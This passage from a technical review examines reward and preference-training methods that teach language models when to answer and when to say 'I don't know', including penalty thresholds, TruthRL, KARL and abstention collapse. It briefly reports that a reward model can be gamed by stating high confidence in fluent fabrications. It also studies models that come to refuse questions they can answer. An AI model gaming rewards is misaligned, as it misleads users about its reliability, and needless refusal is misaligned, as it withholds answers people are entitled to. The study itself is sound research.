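On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3 8B had an expected calibration error of 17 percentage points after ordinary PPO, 12 after PPO-M and 5 after PPO-C, while accuracy stayed at 76–77%. But its stated confidence hardly got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (counting ties as half) was 58% after ordinary PPO, 56% after PPO-M and 58% after PPO-C. Most of the improvement in calibration on this test therefore seems to come from lower confidence overall.

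Neither method uses reference answers, so both are easy to apply, but they tie confidence to the reward model's scores. A fluent fabrication that scores above average gets a higher reward if the model states high confidence in it. The PPO-C formula also gives the highest rewards for extreme confidence levels. If a response's expected score is even slightly above average, stating 100% confidence maximises the expected reward.

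### What later comparisons found

The results from 2023 and 2024 come from models several generations old. More recent papers have rerun R-Tuning and RLKF as baselines on newer, though still small, models. Gao and colleagues used a DPO version of RLKF to train two of these newer models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The table gives the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers on that dataset.

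| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / abstained / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 39% / 6% / 55% | 23% / 33% / 45% |
| R-Tuning | 25% / 57% / 18% | 9% / 87% / 3% |
| RLKF with DPO | 29% / 31% / 41% | 25% / 43% / 32% |
| GRPO with a three-way reward | 35% / 54% / 12% | 12% / 83% / 5% |

For Llama, the three-way reward produced more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than RLKF, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues had found with PPO. For Qwen, RLKF kept twice as many correct answers as the three-way reward but produced six times as many errors, so the choice depends on how harmful an error is. RLKF also generalised poorly to other datasets. On TriviaQA, Qwen's abstentions fell from 17% to 2% and its wrong answers rose from 33% to 57%.

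Wei and colleagues tested plain DPO on Llama-3.1-8B with access to retrieved documents. If none of 256 sampled answers to a question was correct, they ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer. For all other questions, they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, the trained model abstained on about 6% of questions, slightly less than the 8% before training, and its error rate stayed at 44%. The sampling rule may be part of the reason, because abstention was the preferred response only for questions the model almost never answers correctly.

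Fixed pairs also go out of date as the model changes. When the team rebuilt the pairs after each round of DPO, errors on CRAG fell to 30% by the third round, with 58% of answers correct. A fourth round made both figures worse. GRPO, which scores fresh responses throughout training, gave 19% wrong answers and 57% correct ones with a three-way reward. Teams promoting a competing method ran all of these baselines, so the size of the gaps is somewhat uncertain.

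### An order doesn't set a threshold

Preference pairs don't record how much worse a fabrication is than an abstention. The trained model still ends up with a confidence threshold above which it answers instead of abstaining, and that threshold comes from choices the developer may have made for other reasons.

Suppose the training data contains many obscure birthdays, on which the model's answers are right with probability $p$, and the reward model can't tell which ones are right. The developer creates one pair for each sampled answer, marking the answer as preferred to "I don't know" only if it is right. A share $1-p$ of the pairs then favours abstaining, and the reward model learns a reward gap of $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ in favour of "I don't know". It therefore prefers abstaining when $p$ is below 50%. If the dataset includes three copies of every pair with a wrong answer, the gap becomes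 $\log\frac{3(1-p)}{p}$ and this threshold rises to 75%.

Gao and colleagues, also using numerical rewards, found that the mix of training questions can strongly affect how often a model abstains. When they trained only on questions the model already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions, compared with 41% after training on the standard mix.

If the same type of response is preferred in every pair about a certain kind of question, the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-probability gap between the two responses grows, so no finite gap minimises it. How far training shifts the model towards the preferred type then depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of steps.

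Developers can write severity into the loss by adding a margin. In pairs where a fabrication loses, they replace the gap $\Delta$ in $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ with $\Delta - m$, so that the loss stays high until abstaining leads by more than $m$. In the birthday example with single copies, the threshold becomes

$$p = \frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(m) + 0.5}$$

A margin of 2.2 raises it from 50% to 64%, but no margin can raise it above 67%. Adding copies of a pair or giving the pair more weight has no such limit.

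The loss can also include confidence. Leng and colleagues added their confidence pairs to DPO with an adjustable weight, and report lower calibration error without a loss of accuracy. Each pair still only ranks high confidence above low confidence or the reverse, and does not specify whether the right figure is 60% or 90%. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about drug doses only when it is at least 90% sure can approximate that threshold with weighted pairs, but would have to work out the weights from the mix of data and check the result after training. With a numerical reward, the threshold follows directly from the three scores.

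## How large should the penalty for a wrong answer be, and what does it do in training?

Numerical scores let a developer choose the confidence threshold first and work out the penalty from it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the model's best answer is right with probability $p$, giving it earns on average

$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is above 0 when $p > L/(1+L)$. The table applies four penalties to a question the model has a 60% chance of getting right.

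| Penalty $L$ | Answer if $p$ is above | Average reward for answering at $p = 0.6$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

Abstaining can also have a reward of its own, $a$. Answering then has to earn more than $a$ on average, and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{a+L}{1+L}$$

With $L = 1$ and $a = 0.4$, the threshold is 70%. On the 60% question, answering still earns 0.2 on average, but abstaining now earns 0.4. A negative $a$ lowers the threshold. At $a = -L$ the threshold is zero and the reward is binary again.

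Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the scores matter. Subtracting $a = 0.4$ from all three scores and dividing by $1-a$ turns +1, +0.4 and −1 into +1, 0 and −2.33, and the threshold is still 70%. GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation, so the two sets of scores train a model identically.

The threshold also determines how many correct answers a model gives up for each further error it avoids. If the model's confidence is accurate and the developer raises the threshold slightly from 75%, the model newly abstains on questions it had about a 75% chance of getting right, so it gives up about three correct answers for each error avoided. If the developer raises the threshold slightly from 90%, the model gives up about nine.

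This reasoning long predates language models. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated machine reading of printed characters as a decision problem, with weights set in advance for the consequences of each decision. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for rejecting an input, which is to reject it when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a threshold set by the relative penalties for errors and rejections. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how rejections vary.

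*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of input. An overconfident language model has the same problem. If only 70% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence are correct, it will still give those answers under a penalty of 3, and lose an average of 0.2 points on each.

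In a 2023 talk on truthfulness, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued for numerical feedback on uncertainty. According to The Decoder, he said that imitation can teach a model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning can teach it when. OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better it was.

### One penalty can't suit every user

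A penalty fixed in training applies one judgement of how bad errors are to every use of the model. If a developer trains with $L = 3$, the model withholds answers that are less than 75% likely to be right. Someone preparing for a pub quiz may want any answer that is more likely right than wrong, so they miss those between 50% and 75%. A nurse checking a dose may want only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, but the model will still offer one with an 80% chance. With the nurse's penalty of $L = 9$, that answer loses one point on average.

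In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with penalties from 0 to 20 and scored each copy under every penalty. The task was Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about who is telling the truth and who is lying. The copy trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 when scored without one and −2.36 when scored with a penalty of 20. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 when scored with a penalty of 20. On harder competition-style mathematics, with a larger model, the copy trained on the matching penalty came first for three of the five penalties tested. For the other two, its score was close to those of copies trained on neighbouring penalties.

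Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, $t$, in each test question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This is the formula above solved for the penalty, so a threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, 75% means 3 (their paper prints 2, which doesn't fit the formula) and 90% means 9. India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT also deducted points for wrong answers, as their instructions stated.

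Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error does in real use, but that harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Kalai and colleagues expect that developers would find it hard to agree on one value to use without stating it in the prompt. If the prompt states the confidence threshold, grading is objective even when the threshold is somewhat arbitrary or random. A single model could also score best at every stated threshold, because it can adjust to each. When the threshold is hidden, a model that guesses readily scores best under some penalties and a more cautious one under others.

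They call the desired adjustment behavioural calibration. The model doesn't have to state a probability, because an auditor can run the same questions at several thresholds and compare accuracy and error rates. The proposal is about tests, but a developer can put the same sentence in training prompts and change the reward to match. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with a single model, drawing the penalty at random for each prompt. The model became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match the copies trained on one penalty each.

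### Announcing the scores without training on them

Existing models do not seem to adjust to a stated penalty without further training. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science, and announced penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −1.6 under a penalty of 25, so it would do better by never answering.

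Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override training that rewards any answer over none, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. If a model's confidence in each answer is 99.9%, it should still answer under a penalty of 100, so overconfidence would produce the same flat results as a failure to account for the penalty. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro and others from 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

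Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, got a much larger effect with a prompt, without changing the model's training. The prompt asks the model for its confidence, announces +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and adds five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. When the model abstains, the researchers use a second prompt to make it guess, so they can check whether the withheld answer would have been right.

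They tested three models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about little-known people and things. These are the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Model | Plain question: correct / abstained / wrong | I-CALM: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45% / 3% / 52% | 36% / 44% / 20% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56% / 0% / 44% | 48% / 29% / 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31% / 4% / 66% | 22% / 55% / 23% |

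Errors fell by 22 to 43 points, and correct answers fell by 8 or 9. Just telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had less predictable results. It worked almost as well as I-CALM for Gemini, but with this instruction Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions.

A fairer comparison is between I-CALM and a rule that keeps only the answers in which the model states the most confidence, up to the same coverage. Zong and colleagues score each method by the share of would-be errors it withholds minus the share of would-be correct answers it withholds. They report that I-CALM improves on the best such rule by 28.7%, but this is the average of a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini.

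All three parts of the prompt affected GPT-5 mini. Without the announced scores, its coverage rose from 56% to 76%, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 43%. Leaving out the principles also raised coverage, but by less. When the prompt didn't ask for confidence, coverage dropped to 25%, and the model was worse at choosing which questions to abstain on.

However, the model did not decide when to answer by calculating from the scores. Zong and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini that some extreme scores would apply. The second column gives the confidence threshold at which a model maximising the announced score would start to answer.

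| Correct / abstain / wrong | Threshold | Would-be errors withheld | Would-be correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / +0.4 / −1 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / +0.4 / −1 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / +0.4 / −100 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / +40 / −1 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

In experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, a hundredfold penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, although even 40 points for "I don't know" did not stop the model answering. A prompt that sets out these rewards and penalties can make a model more cautious, but a developer can't use the formula to predict how cautious.

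### How the threshold enters GRPO

Training applies the penalty whether or not the model can do the sum. In a GRPO group, let $c$ be the share of correct responses and $w$ the share of wrong ones, with abstentions making up the rest. The group's average reward is $c - Lw$. An abstention scores 0, so training makes abstaining more probable when the average is negative, which means when

$$\frac{c}{c+w} < \frac{L}{1+L}$$

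The left side is the model's accuracy on the attempts in that group, and the right side is the threshold. GRPO therefore uses the model's actual success rate on the question in place of its confidence. In a group with four correct responses, three wrong ones and one abstention, 57% of the attempts are correct. The average reward is +0.125 with $L = 1$, so training discourages abstaining, and −0.625 with $L = 3$, so training encourages it.

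Dividing by the standard deviation has a less obvious effect. If a group contains only fabrications and abstentions, the division cancels the size of the gap between them, so a penalty of 0.1 gives the same update as a penalty of 10. The same goes for any group with just two kinds of outcome. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain all three, which are the questions the model sometimes gets right. (Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out this division, so in their experiments a larger penalty also meant larger updates.)

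### TruthRL: plus one, zero, minus one

Wei and colleagues used the simplest version of this reward in their method, TruthRL, with $L = 1$, $a = 0$ and a threshold of 50%. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Because the binary reward gives abstentions and fabrications the same score, abstention soon fell to nearly zero.

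With the three-way reward, abstention grew more common over training in groups with only errors and abstentions, and less common in groups that also had a correct answer. Wei and colleagues say the second kind of group penalises abstention. By the arithmetic above, that is true only if more than half the attempted answers are right. For example, the reward still favours abstaining in a group with one correct response, six wrong ones and one abstention.

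They trained on CRAG and tested on three other datasets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Questions in the last two require combining several facts. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly and wrongly without retrieved documents. It abstained on the rest.

| Test | Prompt only: correct / wrong | Binary reward: correct / wrong | Three-way reward: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
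| CRAG | 40.1% / 44.5% | 42.8% / 57.2% | 38.7% / 16.3% |
| Natural Questions | 43.9% / 49.2% | 47.4% / 52.6% | 43.8% / 30.9% |
| HotpotQA | 34.0% / 53.9% | 40.2% / 59.8% | 33.2% / 18.9% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5% / 64.7% | 16.4% / 83.6% | 8.2% / 16.0% |
| Average | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |

TruthRL cut average errors by 33 points compared with the untrained model, while accuracy fell by 1 point. But training with the binary reward raised accuracy, so TruthRL's accuracy was about 6 points lower than the binary model's. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was 10 points (18.6% against 28.6%), but TruthRL's error rate was 12.9% rather than 70.6%. Few users would prefer the binary model. For Llama, it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.13 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

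The trained Llama model followed the threshold only imperfectly on harder questions. On MuSiQue, it answered 24% of the questions and got a third of those right, although the reward made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 50%. It scored −7.7, whereas a model that always abstained would have scored 0. With retrieved documents, its score rose to −0.9.

On school mathematics (GSM8K), which is far from its training data, the TruthRL model abstained on under 3% of problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. So TruthRL did not simply teach the model to say "I don't know". A model trained by relabelling the answers to unknown questions as "I don't know" abstained on 91% of the problems.

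The benefit is smaller for better models. With retrieval on CRAG, the error rate fell from 38.4% to 17.3% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average error rate across the four tests fell from 28.6% to 21.0%.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention on questions outside the model's knowledge, which they identified as those with no correct answer in 256 samples. On these questions, "I don't know" earned +1 and every other response −1. Adding this to the binary reward cut Llama's average error rate with retrieval from 47.7% to 38.3%. Adding it to the three-way reward left errors unchanged at about 19% and lowered the truthfulness score (accuracy minus errors) from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute this result to the labels, which they fixed before training and did not update as the model's knowledge changed. If the model learns to answer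 one of these questions during training, it is still penalised for answering correctly.

### Moving the scores

Wei and colleagues trained the Llama model with three rewards for abstaining and tested it on CRAG with retrieval.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

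From the first row to the second, correct answers fell by 1.1 points and errors fell by 7.5. In the next step, correct answers fell by 6.1 points and errors by 3.6, so 1.7 correct answers were lost for each error removed. In theory, that ratio should lie between one, at a threshold of 50%, and three, at 75%.

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining because it gives the highest truthfulness score, but that score also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to users, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The result is stronger evidence for matching rewards to how developers value each outcome than for using 0 in general.

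In the mathematics results of Mohamadi and colleagues, larger penalties reduced errors but lost more correct answers for each error avoided. Without a penalty, Qwen3.5-4B got about 89% of the problems right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut errors to 6.25% and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 therefore lost about seven correct answers for each error avoided. On the logic puzzles, a penalty of 1 cut errors from about 15% to below 2%, and a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on everything.

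In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / abstained / wrong | Qwen-3-4B: correct / abstained / wrong |
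|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 0% / 51% | 61% / 0% / 39% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 7% / 46% | 60% / 7% / 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 78% / 6% | 56% / 16% / 27% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 100% / 0% | 48% / 41% / 10% |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a threshold of 25% abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, and neither model abstained. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen 68%. A threshold of 50% is just above Granite's average and well below Qwen's, and training with it made Granite abstain on most questions and Qwen on few.

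Jha and colleagues recommend moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, to reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. Their results support this only weakly. With about 100 test questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance, and Granite at −0.25 did only slightly better than the untrained model with the fifth option (45% right, 49% wrong). At +0.3, Qwen's error rate was 17 points lower than that of its untrained version with that option, but its rate of correct answers was also 17 points lower.

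The reward had no effect on abstention when the model hardly ever abstained before training. On open-ended mathematics problems, the Granite model initially answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. Jha and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem, so only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained.

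*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes the same difficulty in toy agents that had to learn when to give up on a key that usually works and switch to a hammer. Reinforcement learning taught most of the agents to use the switch well if it was common in their initial training data. When it was rare, training kept rewarding the key and cut the agents' already small probability of using the hammer by a quarter to a half.

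Jha and colleagues got around this by first fine-tuning Granite on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model got 35% of the mathematics problems right, abstained on 39% and got 26% wrong. They compare this with the untrained model, which made twice as many errors. But compared with the model that went straight to reinforcement learning, its share of correct answers was 31 percentage points lower and its share of wrong answers was 8 points lower.

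The first stage can also matter more than the reward. In another version of that stage, Jha and colleagues used "I don't know" as the target only for questions Granite had got wrong. With an abstention reward of 0, the model abstained on 7% of the medical questions, compared with 73% after the random version and 78% with no first stage. With the same first stage and reward, it abstained on 96% of the mathematics problems.

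## Why do penalised models sometimes stop answering, and what prevents it?

Some penalised models come to abstain on nearly every question, a training failure called abstention collapse. This happened to Jha and colleagues' Granite model on medical questions when "I don't know" earned +0.3. With that reward, answering is the better choice only above 65% confidence, so a model that could tell its reliable answers from its guesses would still have given the reliable ones. Milder over-abstention has largely the same causes.

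### What one group of responses teaches

Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question, of which one is correct, four are wrong and three abstain. If the reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the average reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.70.

| Response | Number | Reward | Reward minus average | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
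| Correct | 1 | +1 | +1.375 | +1.98 |
| Abstention | 3 | 0 | +0.375 | +0.54 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.625 | −0.90 |

Training makes both the correct answer and abstaining more probable, even though the model can find the answer, as the group shows. The three abstentions' scores total 1.62, close to the correct answer's 1.98. Under a binary reward, the correct answer would score +2.65 and every other response, including the abstentions, would score −0.38.

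The model is right to abstain here, because only one attempt in five was correct and the threshold is 50%. But its success rate could still improve. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a binary reward, its share of correct answers on Natural Questions rose from 39% to 56%. Abstaining slows this kind of learning because it leaves fewer attempts to learn from. If five-eighths of responses are attempts and a fifth of those are right, a group of eight responses has a 66% chance of containing a correct answer. If only a tenth of responses are attempts, the chance drops to 15%.

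Many groups of sampled responses contain no correct answer. In a pilot study, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They set aside groups that don't directly affect abstention, such as those whose responses are all of one kind. Most of the remaining groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, even a small penalty for wrong answers pushes the model toward abstaining as strongly as a large one.

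Gao and colleagues call the result an abstention trap. With the three-way reward, Llama's share of correct answers dropped early in training at all three batch sizes they tried. At the smallest, 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All responses within a group then received the same reward, so the model stopped learning.

### Abstention that feeds on itself

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, worked out why abstention speeds up once it has begun. Let $u$ be the share of abstentions in a group, and suppose that correct answers are rare. The total push toward abstaining, which is $u$ times the normalised score of an abstention, is then about

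$$\sqrt{u(1-u)}$$

The total push toward abstaining grows as the model abstains more, from 0.22 when 5% of the responses are abstentions to 0.40 at 20% and 0.50 at 50%. Beyond 50% the push weakens, but each abstention still scores above average, so the model keeps moving toward abstaining. A lower reward for abstaining can delay this but doesn't reverse it.

The team tested fixed rewards for abstaining of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, while a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. On this scale the confidence threshold equals the reward for abstaining. Qwen3-8B, which already got 75% of the mathematics test problems right, hardly ever abstained during training. Llama-3.1-8B had got only 19% right, and its abstention rate in training climbed to 100% when the reward was 0.5 or more. It abstained somewhat less on the test problems. The table gives Llama's averages over five tests, and its middle column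 is calculated from the published F1 scores and accuracy on attempted problems.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct, out of all problems | Correct, out of attempted problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 22% |

A model that gets 19% of problems right should abstain often when the threshold is 80%, but it should also attempt the problems it is most likely to solve. This model did not choose well, as only 22% of the answers it still gave were right, barely more than before training.

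Zeng and colleagues describe the opposite failure in strong models. If six responses are correct, one is wrong and one abstains, a reward of 0.8 for abstaining is below the group's average of 0.85, so training discourages abstaining. They regard this as a bias. However, the model answered correctly in 86% of its attempts (six of seven), which is above the 80% threshold for answering, so the reward works as designed.

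### Why the KL penalty doesn't hold the model back

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting version, which usually answers most questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that this pull fades as the model stops answering. In their analysis, each response begins with a choice between answering and abstaining. The model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number it computes from the question and $v_0$ is the starting model's value. As before, answering earns $m = p - L(1-p)$ on average. The training signal for $v$ is

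$$\sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

The factor in front of the square brackets multiplies both terms inside them, the reward for answering and the pull of the KL penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The reward signal and the KL pull therefore both shrink towards zero as the model stops answering. Both depend on the responses that the model samples, and almost none of those are answers when the model almost always abstains.

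The KL penalty for abstaining on everything is also small. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, the penalty is $\beta \ln(1/0.12)$, or about 0.02 when $\beta$ is 0.01. So if the starting model loses more than 0.02 points per question on average, always abstaining scores better under this objective than leaving the model unchanged. The usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's responses. Averaging over the starting model's responses instead would make the penalty grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, which would keep the model answering some of the time.

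Weak signals alone would not make a model stop answering questions it can answer. If $v$ could change separately for each question, it would still rise, though slowly, wherever answering earns a positive average reward. Che and colleagues find that collapse also requires that answering every question loses points on average and that the questions share the parameters that determine $v$. Suppose $L = 4.5$, which sets a threshold of 82%. Answering a question that the model gets right 25% of the time earns −3.1 on average, while answering one that it gets right 95% of the time earns +0.7. If most of the training questions are hard, the shared parameters shift toward abstaining on every question, including the easy ones. The average reward rises from below zero toward zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

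Group normalisation can also override the developer's chosen penalty. When answers are rare, a group of eight responses usually contains at most one answer. If that answer is wrong and scores −9, while the seven abstentions score 0, the group's average is −1.125, the standard deviation is 2.98 and the answer's normalised score is −2.65. With a penalty of 1, the normalised score is also −2.65, and a lone correct answer scores +2.65. In such groups, every penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering becomes 50%.

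With an intended threshold of 90%, training now encourages answers that are 50% to 90% likely to be right, which the developer wanted the model to withhold. As these answers become more common, a single group contains several of them, the original penalty takes effect again and the model starts abstaining again. According to Che and colleagues, the answer rate on such questions settles at a level that depends on the group size, on the order of one answer per group.

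### A collapse on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions and a penalty of 4.5. The model's chance of answering correctly was 15–35% for 80% of the training questions and at least 90% for the rest. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for abstaining, so the team could directly measure the probability of answering. Their training algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, which rules out normalisation as the cause of any collapse.

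They then measured this probability on 500 held-out easy questions. In all three runs, the median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer these questions, 94–97% of its answers were correct throughout training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty and the same random draws. The median stayed at 1.000 at every check, so the hard questions had caused the model to abstain on the easy ones. By the end of the original runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was almost zero on the questions checked.

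A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, although this model was more cautious from the start, answering only 51% of its answerable questions when it could abstain. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, and the model began to answer again between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median returned to 1.0 but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many of the easy questions. The theory allows for a late recovery because the signal to answer easy questions becomes tiny but doesn't disappear.

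The researchers built the training mix so that answering everything would lose points, and they tested one family of models on short answers. They did not test free-form abstentions, which have no fixed decision point. Their proof also does not cover ordinary transformers, which use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer, although the models they tested were of this type.

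### Two results for the same three-way reward

The three-way reward does not always cause collapse. Wei and colleagues used it in TruthRL with little loss of correct answers, whereas Gao and colleagues found a much larger rise in abstention when they reran it. Both trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on Natural Questions without retrieved documents.

| Outcome on Natural Questions | Rerun by Gao and colleagues: before → after | Wei and colleagues: before → after |
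|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38.7% → 34.9% | 43.9% → 43.8% |
| Abstained | 6.0% → 53.6% | 6.9% → 25.3% |
| Wrong | 55.3% → 11.5% | 49.2% → 30.9% |

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, so their result shows how far the new behaviour carried over to another dataset. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions itself. For that reason alone, we would expect a larger change in the rerun.

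Gao and colleagues attribute over-abstention to a reward that stays the same whatever the model knows, so groups without correct answers dominate early training. Wei and colleagues argue that their model abstains because it has learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. On the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. Both accounts can be true, since a model can learn where its knowledge ends and still abstain too often on questions it could have learned to answer.

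Che and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the results. The model collapses only if it would lose points overall by answering everything, which may not have been true on TruthRL's training data. The published figures partly support this. With retrieved documents, the untrained Llama model was right more often than wrong on CRAG (49% to 44%). Without them, it was wrong slightly more often than right (45% to 40%), but by a smaller margin than on Natural Questions in the rerun (55% to 39%). TruthRL's penalty is also 1, so normalisation can't change it.

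This reward measures accuracy minus the error rate, which was 23.4 points in the rerun and 12.9 in the original, so the rerun isn't clearly the worse result. The rerun's model is too cautious only if abstaining has a downside for the user that the reward leaves out.

### When the labels clash with the model's knowledge

Supervised fine-tuning can also make models too cautious, even without a reward. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning on data where "I don't know" replaces the answer to each question the model gets wrong. They report that this cut correct answers from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions. They attribute the loss to two conflicts between the training labels and the model's knowledge.

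The static conflict arises when similar questions get opposite labels. Suppose a model knows the capital of one small country but not that of its neighbour. The developer keeps the first answer and replaces the second with "I don't know", but the model's internal representations of the two questions may be almost the same. Training on the second question can then lead the model to abstain on the first. Zhu and colleagues compared the internal representations of questions with opposite labels and found many such pairs.

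In the dynamic conflict, a question may become answerable during fine-tuning while its label is still "I don't know", a problem Wei and colleagues also suspected. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and consistently. On MMLU, the probability it gave the right option rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had been below one half. This includes even slight rises, so the share that became answerable may be much smaller. On TriviaQA, where they measured improvement by counting correct answers among ten samples, the figure was only 12–23%.

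Their remedy, CRaFT, uses the same trial fine-tuning to find questions on which the model is improving, and leaves these out of the "I don't know" set. From the remaining questions, it takes those with the least certain responses as examples of abstention and those with the most certain responses as examples of answering. This should keep similar questions from getting opposite labels, because certainty varies more smoothly than correctness across similar questions.

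CRaFT reduced errors, but it didn't generally bring back the lost answers. It gave a smaller share of correct answers than plain relabelling in seven of eight comparisons. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, plain relabelling gave 64% right and 22% wrong, while CRaFT gave 53% right and 10% wrong. Zhu and colleagues still count this as an improvement because their score weights each error by the starting model's ratio of right to wrong answers, so one error here counts as much as two correct answers.

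### KARL: paying for abstention only when every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning can avoid outdated labels by judging what the model knows from its latest responses, as Gao and colleagues do in KARL. If at least one response in a group is correct, the question counts as solvable. Correct answers then receive +1, while wrong answers and abstentions receive −1. If no response is correct, abstentions receive +1 and wrong answers −1. With these rewards, each abstention in the group with one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions has a normalised score of −0.38 instead of +0.54.

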